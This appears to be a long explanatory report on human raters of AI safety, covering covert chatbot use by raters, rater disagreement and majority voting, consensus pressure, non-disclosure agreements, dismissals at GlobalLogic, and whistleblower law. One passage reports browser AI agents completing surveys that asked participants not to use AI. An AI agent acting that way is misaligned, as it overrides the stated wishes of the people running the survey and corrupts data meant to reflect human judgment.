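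Some evaluators learn to match another rater instead of a set of answers. In the Guardian article that Casilli reprints, a GlobalLogic worker says that raters who disagreed had to hold "consensus meetings", where in practice the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers. Afterward, the two recorded ratings match. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the newspaper that such cooperation can improve accuracy, but people with more cultural capital or motivation tend to sway the result. Keeping each rater's original answer would at least let the client see how often raters withdrew a flag in a meeting.

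### Evaluators who ask a chatbot

Some GlobalLogic raters were told to consult Gemini, but other workers use chatbots without telling anyone. Recent measurements come from online surveys, where people have similar reasons to save effort. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a questionnaire about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. In the basic five-minute version, they flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for suspected chatbot use. All the participants had approval rates above 98%. The researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who admitted to it may have been clicking at random. Still, the gap is so large that where a vendor recruits probably matters a great deal.

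In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers reported seeing chatbot use. This figure does not measure how many workers used chatbots. Of those 44 researchers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Xu and Malkin's data do not support relying on speed. Their suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. A vendor that looks only for fast workers could miss most chatbot users.

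Other checks did better. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Perhaps the suspected users relied on the chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. When asked the shape of a red ball, they mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while other people tended to write "round" or "circle". Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired. At least 27% of participants still appeared to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

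Most of these signs are missing when an evaluator only has to click "safe" or "unsafe". Xu and Malkin's main method checks for pasted text, but an evaluator can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and click on its verdict without copying or pasting anything. Switching to another browser tab was an unreliable sign even in the survey, and evaluators often have to leave the page to check facts. Scale AI says it looks for text that resembles a chatbot's and for unusual patterns of behavior, but it does not publish how often these methods are right. Written justifications would give a vendor more to examine, but they would make each report more work.

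AI agents that operate a browser can fill in the whole form. Xu and Malkin tried three in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused all 90 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 when the survey asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 in that condition. When agents did finish a survey, they nearly always said they were AI if asked. Clients shouldn't rely on agents to refuse or identify themselves in safety rating tasks. Some of the refusals were because the survey asked for personal opinions, which a rating task may not do, and newer agents may behave differently.

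Chatbot use does not always make the ratings worse. On obvious failures, a good chatbot may well do better than a person who spends two minutes on each answer. The greater danger is that the client mistakes the ratings for independent human opinions. Suppose the client uses them to test an automated judge that misses 12 of every 100 failures. If the evaluators have secretly asked the model behind the judge, they miss the same 12, and the judge appears to catch every failure.

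Golden questions chosen by a reward model are poorly suited to catching workers who use chatbots, because a question that one model answers with near certainty is probably easy for a chatbot too. Failures that people can recognize but common chatbots miss would make better checks. A client could find some by testing several chatbots on failures that experts have confirmed and keeping the ones the chatbots miss. It would have to repeat the search whenever a better model came out.

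## Disagreement between evaluators

When two evaluators reach different verdicts on the same answer, the disagreement lowers the agreement score of at least one of them. Yet both may have worked carefully, and a single evaluator's report is sometimes the client's only warning about a dangerous answer. The client's response should depend on why the evaluators disagreed.

### Four reasons to disagree about one answer

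Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she drinks heavily every day and wants to stop without seeing a doctor. The chatbot praises her decision, gives her a plan for stopping within three days and suggests that she "talk to someone" if she feels unwell. Some evaluators pass this answer and others report it.

Carelessness is one possible reason for the disagreement, since someone in a hurry may read only the friendly opening and click "safe". Unclear rules are another. If the client forbids medical advice that doesn't refer the user to a professional, one evaluator may think "talk to someone" is enough and another may not. Some evaluators may not know enough to see the danger. Heavy drinkers who stop too quickly can have seizures, and a person who doesn't know this will see nothing wrong with a three-day plan, however carefully they read it. People who know the risk can also sincerely disagree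 about what is harmful. One doctor may object to any plan for stopping at home, while another may think even a flawed plan is safer than leaving the user to stop overnight.

Quality checks help against carelessness, better wording helps with unclear rules, and a specialist can supply missing knowledge, but none of these will settle a disagreement between experts who approach the question differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether a chatbot's answers were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to their different frameworks for judging the answers.

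Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make similar distinctions and add that the material may contain too little information. For example, nobody can say how dangerous the three-day plan is without knowing how much the user drinks. They also cite research on managers who treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay many annotators, even though widespread disagreement more likely comes from unclear instructions or unanswerable questions.

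In practice, the reasons evaluators disagree overlap. A rule against "offensive language" leaves open whether a model may quote a slur for educational purposes, and whoever clarifies the rule has to make a value judgment, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*.

A client can separate some of the reasons evaluators disagree by showing them the same answer again a few weeks later. Those who were careless will often change their verdict, while those who sincerely disagree or have misunderstood the rules will usually repeat it. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in a computational linguistics archive.

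### What many raters thought of the same conversations

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to show whether a lone dissenter represents 5% of people or 40%. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more for *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Raters judged a chatbot's last response in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. In the other part, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited them to cover different combinations of age and race or ethnicity.

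The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a yes to any of them counted as an "unsafe" rating. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the other 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

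In-house safety experts, who also write rating guidelines, labeled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The researchers aimed for an even split between safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts' labels divided that way, the majority missed about 60% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe. This does not prove the crowd wrong, because the experts knew the company's policies better and may also have been stricter than most users would want.

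Later studies confirm that the raters disagreed a great deal, but demographics explain little of it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports chance-corrected agreement of only 0.24 and a weak demographic signal. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses DICES-350 to test whether language models can stand in for human raters. It reports agreement of 0.20 across the whole pool and between 0.14 and 0.25 within each of 13 demographic groups, so raters of the same age, sex or race agreed with each other hardly more than the pool as a whole did. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which people's moral values or individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. The paper still considers demographics a useful substitute because values are expensive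 to measure.

A client that checks its automated judge only against pooled labels can miss failures within particular groups of raters. In *AltRA-Test*, four language models passed the comparison with the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 groups. Two of the others failed narrowly, and only among Latinx raters.

Oesterling and colleagues tried to recover the raters' reasons from their labels alone. For each rater, they fitted simple rules that listed which features of a conversation led to an "unsafe" label, then compared these with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot replied safely, apparently because they had misunderstood the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had passed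 such replies, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

The method also found differences between groups, such as college-educated raters judging a reply that suggested tea for a cough to be unsafe while those with a high school education or less rated it safe. This could reflect different values or different medical knowledge, and the labels can't show which. The analysis also counts all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, so some of the unusual rules may result from carelessness.

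DICES is small, and its chatbot was less capable than today's. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that DICES also does not systematically focus on cases likely to divide people, so disagreement on borderline answers could be greater. Disagreement appears even higher in a newer dataset, for which *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that ratings of the same answer differed 85.3% of the time, with about three raters per answer. But this figure includes any difference on a five-point scale, so a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement even if both raters would accept the answer.

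### What a majority vote discards

Clients commonly combine several ratings into one label by majority vote, which works well when most evaluators notice the problem. If each of three evaluators independently notices an obvious failure 90% of the time, a majority notices it 97.2% of the time.

If each of three evaluators notices a subtle failure only 30% of the time, a majority vote is less likely to report it than a single evaluator is. Assuming the evaluators work independently, the chance that exactly two notice it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, and the chance that all three do is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The majority therefore reports it 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for one evaluator working alone. The chance that at least one evaluator notices it is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, so in about two-thirds of the cases where someone notices the failure, the other two evaluators outvote them.

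Adding evaluators makes this worse. The majority reports the failure 16.3% of the time with five evaluators and 9.9% of the time with nine. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for odd numbers of voters, extra votes reduce errors only if each voter is right at least half the time. The paper's analysis assumes that this condition holds, which is reasonable for deciding whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but not for recognizing that ginkgo is the wrong treatment for a movement disorder.

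The client could instead act on any single report, but this would cause more false alarms. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers, 100 of them subtle failures, if each evaluator also wrongly reports 5% of acceptable answers.

| Rule | Failures reported (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 22 | 7 |
| Any one of three | 66 | 128 |

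If the client acts when any evaluator reports a failure, rather than only when a majority do, it finds 44 more failures but gets 122 more false alarms, nearly three for each additional failure. If only ten of the 1,000 answers were failures, the client would get about 30 false alarms for each additional failure found. That may be acceptable when the failures are instructions for making a weapon, but hardly when they are mild rudeness.

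These figures assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently. If all the evaluators notice only the same 30 of the 100 failures, all three rules yield those 30 and the extra evaluators add nothing. Three people without medical training will probably all miss the error in the ginkgo answer, so a client would gain more from hiring one nurse than a fourth layperson.

### How contracts produce agreement

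Evaluators may also withhold a report when they expect to be in the minority, because their pay or access to work can depend on an agreement score. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) call this "performative alignment" in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation. Workers who fear losing their pay, particularly in poorer countries, suppress their own judgment and guess what the requester wants.

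The effect could be large. If evaluators who notice the subtle failure report it only half the time, the chance that each one reports it falls from 30% to 15%. A majority then reports it 6.1% of the time, and at least one evaluator does so 38.6% of the time. Acting on every report helps less in this case, because much of the dissent never reaches the client. Munir and colleagues cite only three papers for performative alignment, and their review covers annotation in general, so how often safety evaluators behave this way is unknown.

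Workers may defer to the client even without a threat. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, observed two image-labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. In Buenos Aires, a question that an annotator couldn't resolve went to a reviewer, then a team leader, then a quality analyst and finally the client, who had the last word. One reviewer had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project, but when the client rejected the work, she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

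On another project, a potential client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station. The quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and colleagues conclude that the workers had come to focus on what the client would want rather than on what the data contained. Most annotators did not feel that anyone was imposing a view on them, and they described the labels as obvious.

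Evaluators can reasonably defer to the client on whether a model may repeat a user's slur, because that is a question of policy. But the client's authority doesn't settle factual questions, such as whether ginkgo treats a movement disorder. If both kinds of question go to the same reviewers, a reviewer with no medical knowledge can overrule an evaluator who is right.

In the article that Casilli reprints, the GlobalLogic worker who described consensus meetings between disagreeing raters also said that guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently. Two raters could therefore disagree because one had learned a newer version. Raters could also sincerely disagree about some prompts, such as "when is corruption good?"

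Suppose two raters each independently notice 30% of subtle failures and settle their disagreements in such a meeting. Both notice 9% of the failures, and exactly one of them notices another 42%. If the more domineering rater wins every argument, as in her account, and is no more likely than the other to be right, the pair reports half of the failures that only one rater noticed. Together they report 9% plus 21%, or 30%, which is what one rater would have found alone. The client therefore pays for a second rater and a meeting without learning of any more failures.

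Discussion can work better under a different rule. In the Dutch breast screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed the ones they disagreed about. They referred the woman for further tests if either still thought it necessary. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 screenings. The discussions prevented 25 referrals, which would have found only two cancers.

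### The case for consistency

Clients have good reasons to want evaluators to agree. Users can fairly expect a safety policy to apply in the same way whoever is on shift, and comparisons between models also depend on consistent judgments. Suppose half of the evaluators mark 8% of answers as failures and the stricter half mark 12%, for an average of 10%. If the stricter group does three-quarters of the work on the next model, the measured failure rate rises to 11% even if that model is no worse.

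The founder of the Sofia company held "alignment meetings" because, she told Miceli and colleagues, problems came less from laziness than from people interpreting the requirements differently. Annotators at both companies found the work easier when the client gave clear instructions, and tended to feel overwhelmed when it didn't.

Much dissent is error. Some DICES raters judged the user instead of the chatbot, and it would be a mistake to record their verdicts as a minority view on safety. Liao and colleagues studied more than 212,000 image-labeling tasks on a professional platform and found that disagreement with the majority depended mainly on the image's ambiguity, the worker's skill and how long the worker had been working without a break. In a simulation, they predicted which planned labels would end up in the minority and canceled them. This removed over 35% of the repeat labels and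 still gave the same majority verdict more than 99.9% of the time.

That is a real saving on tasks that most people get right, but it could be dangerous for subtle failures. The system learns to predict who will disagree with the majority, and that includes evaluators who regularly notice what others miss. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers may contain useful information, but they measure success by agreement with the majority.

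Cancer screening offers a better test of dissent because doctors eventually learn who was right. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) analyzed data on 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Screening found cancer in about 2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, compared with 16% of those flagged by both. Lone flags were much less reliable, but they still accounted for 23% of the cancers found.

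### Distributions, second reviews and written reasons

Evaluations can preserve dissent by recording the share of evaluators who reported each answer instead of a single verdict. A client could then distinguish an answer that 40% of people consider dangerous from one that nobody objects to. But estimating that share precisely takes many ratings. If one of three evaluators reports an answer, the result is statistically compatible with a true share from about 1% to 90%, while 30 reports from 100 evaluators narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. DICES-350 raters typically took two minutes to rate a conversation, so 104 ratings at $15 an hour would cost $52 per conversation. A client could afford that for a sample of important answers, but not for every test.

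The shares also depend on who the evaluators are. Munir and colleagues cite research in which changing the makeup of a simulated jury altered 14% of verdicts on toxic comments. *AltRA-Test* points out that diverse labels alone aren't enough to distinguish a minority perspective from noise.

Separate review of minority reports is cheaper and more useful for finding missed failures. The Dutch study shows the trade-off. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read every mammogram. Their flags did not count directly toward a referral, but radiologists later reviewed the 713 cases that only the radiographers had flagged.

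| Women referred | Number referred | Cancers found | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those chosen by the two radiologists | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% |
| Also those chosen on review of radiographers' flags | 1,570 | 564 | 73.2% |
| Also everyone else the radiographers flagged | 2,161 | 592 | 76.9% |

The review found 36 more cancers with 122 more referrals, or about three referrals per cancer. Referring the other 591 women as well would have found 28 more cancers, at about 21 referrals per cancer. So the review removed most of the false alarms, but the senior radiologists, despite their training and good intentions, also turned down 28 of the 64 women with cancer whom only the junior radiographers had flagged.

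In the example with three evaluators, 166 of the 1,000 answers have exactly one report. Suppose a specialist reviews these and confirms 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms. The client then finds 61 failures with 13 false alarms, compared with 22 failures and 7 false alarms by majority vote. At six minutes per answer, the specialist's review takes about 17 hours, compared with 300 hours for the original reviews. If the specialist recognized only 56% of the real failures, as the Dutch radiologists did with the cancers that radiographers had found, the client would still find 46.

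The client should also keep the dismissed reports. In Norwegian cancer screening, radiologists dismissed the flags on 30,242 women. Most dismissals were right, and only 117 of these women had a cancer diagnosed before the next screening. But the odds of such a diagnosis were 2.4 times as high for them as for women whom neither radiologist had flagged. If the client has time to retest only some of the answers it passed, it could sensibly start with those that someone had reported.

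Written reasons make a second review more effective. The Dutch radiologists knew what to look for because they knew which abnormality the radiographers had seen. Likewise, a note that "stopping this fast can cause seizures" gives the specialist a claim to check. Reasons can also reveal context that a label leaves out. Munir and colleagues describe research in conflict zones where disagreement over hate speech reached 71%, and local experts had to discuss the cases to clarify what the words meant there.

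Oesterling and colleagues object that collecting reasons is expensive and that people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. Requiring a reason only from those who report a failure would also discourage reports, as longer forms do. A client can avoid this by waiting until the verdicts are submitted, then asking every evaluator for a reason only where the verdicts differ. In the example, the three evaluators disagree on 191 answers. If each spends one minute per answer explaining their verdict, the work takes less than ten hours in total and costs about $143. An evaluator's explanation can also be right about seizures even if it misdescribes how they reached their verdict.

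## Confidentiality agreements and the freedom to report

Evaluators sometimes learn things that don't fit into a verdict or a short note. They may notice that reviewers keep dismissing reports of the same dangerous advice, or that the client's published figures don't match what they saw. Whom they can tell depends partly on their non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing specified information.

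Someone who catches the ginkgo answer can report it inside the project, by flagging it or telling a team leader. They can also bypass the vendor and tell the client or a regulator, or tell the public, for instance through a journalist. Most NDAs are meant to prevent public disclosure. There is no reason for them to forbid reports inside the project, because the client already has the answer on its own servers. But internal reports are the most likely to enter the client's count of failures, so an NDA can lower that count only if it discourages reports that it doesn't forbid.

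### How an NDA can discourage permitted reports

A confidentiality agreement can discourage reporting by leaving evaluators unsure whom they may tell. For example, an evaluator who deals only with the vendor's team leader and has promised not to share information "outside the project" may not know whether the client's own safety team counts as outside. A lawyer could tell them, but might charge more than the evaluator earns in a day. Asking the vendor would reveal that they have something to report.

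Evaluators may also fear for their jobs. At the median pay and hours in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a worker earns $435 a week and would lose $5,655 over 13 weeks without work. If an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that writing to the client will get them fired, the expected loss is $113, or about seven and a half hours' pay. They gain nothing if the client fixes the model. An NDA adds the risk of a lawsuit and gives the vendor a ready justification for firing them. But a worker the vendor can drop at any time has much of this fear even without an NDA.

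An NDA or a workplace rule can also stop colleagues from comparing what they have seen. Suppose 1% of the answers in a test give dangerous advice about alcohol withdrawal, and each of ten evaluators reviews 100 answers. Each evaluator will see one such answer on average and may take it for a fluke. A given evaluator has only about an 8% chance of seeing three or more. Together they will see about ten, which is clearly a pattern. The client could find the pattern by pooling their reports, but only if most of the evaluators flag these answers and put them in the same category.

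Vendors have a good reason to limit conversations among evaluators, who can use them to identify hidden checks or copy each other's verdicts.

### Two NDAs from Sama

Outsiders rarely see evaluators' NDAs, and some workers don't have a copy of their own. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues obtained two of them through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people demand the personal data an organization holds about them. They argued that workers outside Europe can also use this right if their employer sends personal data into or out of the EU.

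Five workers in Kenya and Nigeria requested their employment documents. Three had worked for Teleperformance, an outsourcing company headquartered in Paris, and two for Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands. Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied. The exchanges lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, and four of the workers received contracts or an appointment letter. Only the two from Sama received NDAs, which Sama had not given them when it hired them.

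Clause 1 defines confidential information to include information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, this in practice prevents workers from revealing their own hours, tasks and performance standards. Clause 6 keeps the agreement in force for five years after the job ends. Clause 7 lets Sama seek both money and a court order barring a worker from speaking. Such clauses are common in commercial NDAs, but a low-paid moderator can hardly afford to contest a court order.

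Clause 1 of the NDA is broad enough to make a worker hesitate before telling a client or regulator that quotas leave no time to do the work properly. An outsider would need that information about working conditions to judge whether a low failure rate is believable. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that the clauses stop workers from reporting a failure to a supervisor. But workers without a copy of the NDA couldn't check its wording. When Sama first sent one of them the document, the page with clauses 4 to 11 was missing, including the clauses on duration and court orders.

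Two NDAs from one vendor show that such terms exist, but not that they are common. Teleperformance sent none, so it is unclear whether the company uses them. Both Sama workers moderated online posts, and Sama may use different terms for people who test AI models. The sample also leaves out the people NDAs affect most, because all five workers had already spoken publicly about their jobs, and someone too frightened to speak would be unlikely to join such a study.

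The workers attributed their silence at work more to job insecurity than to secrecy. One said that raising concerns had no influence and could get workers fired because contracts were so short, and Sama had once renewed a worker's contract for a single week.

### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, describes three dismissals at GlobalLogic in early 2025 after workers spoke up about working conditions. On January 21, Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, and other union members used the company's social channels to send a survey on pay and conditions to all 1,800 of their colleagues. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about movies and pets but said that money, days off and benefits were not appropriate topics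 to share with everyone at work.

The next day Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 the following Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job.

When Michael Bailey, another super rater, heard that his team's workload would increase, he said it would be nice to have his laid-off colleagues there to help. At a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded with consent, he was told that his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect. He shared the recording in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and saw it, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey. The company also fired a woman after she told her colleagues that accepting extra supervisory work might make them ineligible for the union.

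GlobalLogic declined to comment, so its reasons for the dismissals are not public. Google said Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their employment conditions. The National Labor Relations Board had ruled in January 2025 that Google was the joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified that decision in April. Levario and Bailey complained to the board, which at the time had too few members to decide cases. Fraizer explains that under US labor law, a company that lets employees talk about non-work subjects on the job must also let them talk about their working conditions.

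All three workers had spoken about working conditions or the union, not about failures in Gemini, and Fraizer does not report that GlobalLogic accused any of them of breaking an NDA. The timing of Levario's dismissal suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Still, an evaluator who thinks a task timer is causing missed failures can't say so without complaining about working conditions, and Levario's colleagues saw him dismissed after he bypassed his managers. Union membership nevertheless tripled after the dismissals, and Rachael Sawyer continued to criticize the company under her own name.

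Another restriction affects reports of failures more directly. After the dismissals, GlobalLogic stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions, but still expected them to be 97% accurate. A moderator who doubted the ginkgo claim might be unable to ask a colleague who knew some medicine.

### What specialist testers may publish

Specialist testing organizations are in a stronger position, and some of them exist partly to publish what they find. Their contracts are rarely public either, but a few terms are known. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under an NDA. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said that the other reports on its website had not required such approval. When OpenAI invited individual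 experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told them that membership would not restrict them from publishing their own research, but warned that red-teaming projects often came with NDAs or stayed confidential indefinitely.

A right to approve a report gives the developer more power than a right to remove secrets from it, because the developer can also withhold approval over the report's conclusions. METR's disclosure is not evidence that OpenAI used its power this way, but if a developer did, the effect on the public record could be large. Suppose 20 organizations test a model, six find a serious problem, and the developer blocks three of those six reports. The public would see 17 reports, of which three (18%) describe a serious problem, while the developer would have read all 20, of which six (30%) do.

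Outside testers can also discover problems with the developer's conduct. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of a proposed US law, that such testers are well placed to see whether a developer reports results selectively, designs tests that understate what a model can do, or misleads a regulator. A tester whose contract requires the developer's review before publication could hardly publish such a finding without a dispute, but might take it to the authorities if the law protects them.

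### Whom the law protects

Suppose a vendor's evaluator flags dozens of answers that gave real help with making a chemical weapon, and the client then states in its safety report that testers found none. Whether the evaluator can safely tell a regulator depends on where they work, who pays them and what law the client may have broken.

European law offers the widest protection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They can report a breach of EU law at another organization they deal with through their work, so a vendor's employee can report the client. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and they can go straight to the authorities. Reporting does not breach an NDA if the person reasonably believed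 the report was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing.

The Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act with national authorities, has its own reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months.

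The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up a reporting channel for them, but it lets EU countries or the company decide whether contractors and suppliers' staff can use it. An outsourced evaluator may therefore be guaranteed a way to report concerns to a regulator but not to the client's safety team.

The Directive is also limited to reports about breaches of law, so it covers a report about a bad answer only if the answer breaks a law. A false safety report might well break the AI Act, but a single wrong claim about ginkgo probably doesn't. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains that some of the Act's obligations do not apply yet because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects workers only if EU law governs the working relationship. Someone in Nairobi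 with a Kenyan contract would apparently have no protection, even when testing a model for European users. The GDPR reached further when it helped the workers in Kenya recover their contracts.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bans large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. An employee of the developer who reported the false claim about chemical weapons to the authorities would have legal protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that neither SB 53 nor the state's general whistleblower law protects contractors or organizations that provide evaluations. A vendor's employee might still argue that the general law protects them from their own employer, since it covers employees who report violations of law, but the client could still ask the vendor to take them off the project.

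SB 53 also lets some of a developer's employees report dangers that don't involve a violation of law. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Few of the failures evaluators see would qualify. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law has no such threshold and covers significant harm to even one person.

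The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals a narrower immunity. Companies cannot sue them under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in NDAs with employees and contractors, or they can't claim extra damages or legal fees from those workers under the Act. But the immunity doesn't protect anyone's job or cover disclosures to journalists.

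Congress has been considering broader protection since May 2025. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would cover both employees and independent contractors. They could tell a regulator, the attorney general or Congress about a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". The bill counts a contractor or subcontractor as the employer of anyone it pays, so GlobalLogic could not fire a rater for reporting Google to Congress. No contract could waive these rights.

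The bill gives less protection to an evaluator who wants to report to the client. It protects internal reports to a supervisor, or to someone else who can deal with the problem, at the company that pays the evaluator. A vendor's employee who writes directly to the client's safety team does not seem to qualify, because the client doesn't pay them. Gitau and colleagues find a similar gap for staff of independent testing organizations, who are neither employees nor contractors of the developer they want to report. They propose covering anyone who has been given access to a developer's non-public system under a written agreement with that developer.

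Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, shows why such details matter. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

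Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to ban NDAs that discourage people from reporting. As drafted, the bill would stop an employer from enforcing an NDA against someone who had already made a protected report. This wouldn't help an evaluator who reads a broad confidentiality clause, assumes it is valid and never makes the report.

The bill had not become law as of early December 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June attempt to add nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Three House members introduced another bill in October to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces that the Federal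 Trade Commission regulates. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's press release (2026) describes these as the whistleblowers' "current or former workplaces", which fits an evaluator reporting a vendor better than one reporting the vendor's client.

### The case for secrecy

Clients have good reasons to keep evaluation work confidential. Testers often see a model before its release, and competitors would like to know what it can do. A red teamer who publishes a working attack before the developer has fixed the weakness gives it to everyone who wants to misuse the model. If the model has explained how to make a weapon, a transcript of its answer is dangerous. Test conversations may come from real users, who did not agree to let strangers read private information such as details of their illnesses. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them.

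Confidentiality agreements can help testers find more failures. METR received sensitive information about GPT-5 under an NDA, and OpenAI might not have shared it without one. An outside tester who refuses every restriction may have to wait and test the same product as the public after release, when a missed failure can already do harm.

These arguments justify restrictions on publishing prompts, answers and details of unreleased models, but not on reporting a failure to the client, which already has the model and the conversations. A regulator with secure channels can also receive most of this material. The arguments don't explain why an evaluator should conceal the three-minute time limit, although a vendor might not want competitors to know how it organizes its work.

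### Do NDAs reduce the number of recorded failures?

Critics of NDAs could argue that the agreements reduce the number of failures a client records. Four claims have to be true for this to happen: evaluators notice problems that the rating form doesn't capture, their NDAs make them believe they can't raise these problems elsewhere, they would speak up without the NDAs, and the client would then record more failures.

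Evaluators notice problems that the form leaves out. GlobalLogic's raters described rules that excluded repeated slurs, time limits too short for checking, and medical tasks they weren't qualified to do. It is harder to know how often the client was unaware of such problems. Google wrote or approved the rules on slurs, for example, so a rater who objected would have been telling the company something it already knew.

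There is less evidence that NDAs keep evaluators from raising these problems. The Sama clauses are broad enough to have this effect, but Tighanimine and colleagues did not test whether they do. AWU-CWA and TechEquity warn that fear of violating restrictive NDAs hinders collective action, which is different from being afraid to flag an answer. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, argues that restrictive agreements discourage people from informing the government. He offers this as a reason to pass the bill rather than as a measured effect.

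The most direct testimony comes from developers' own staff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues recount that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. An evaluator on $15 an hour has no equity to lose, but has less savings and probably no lawyer. The letter's signatories mainly wanted to warn the public, so their experience is weak evidence about reports inside a project.

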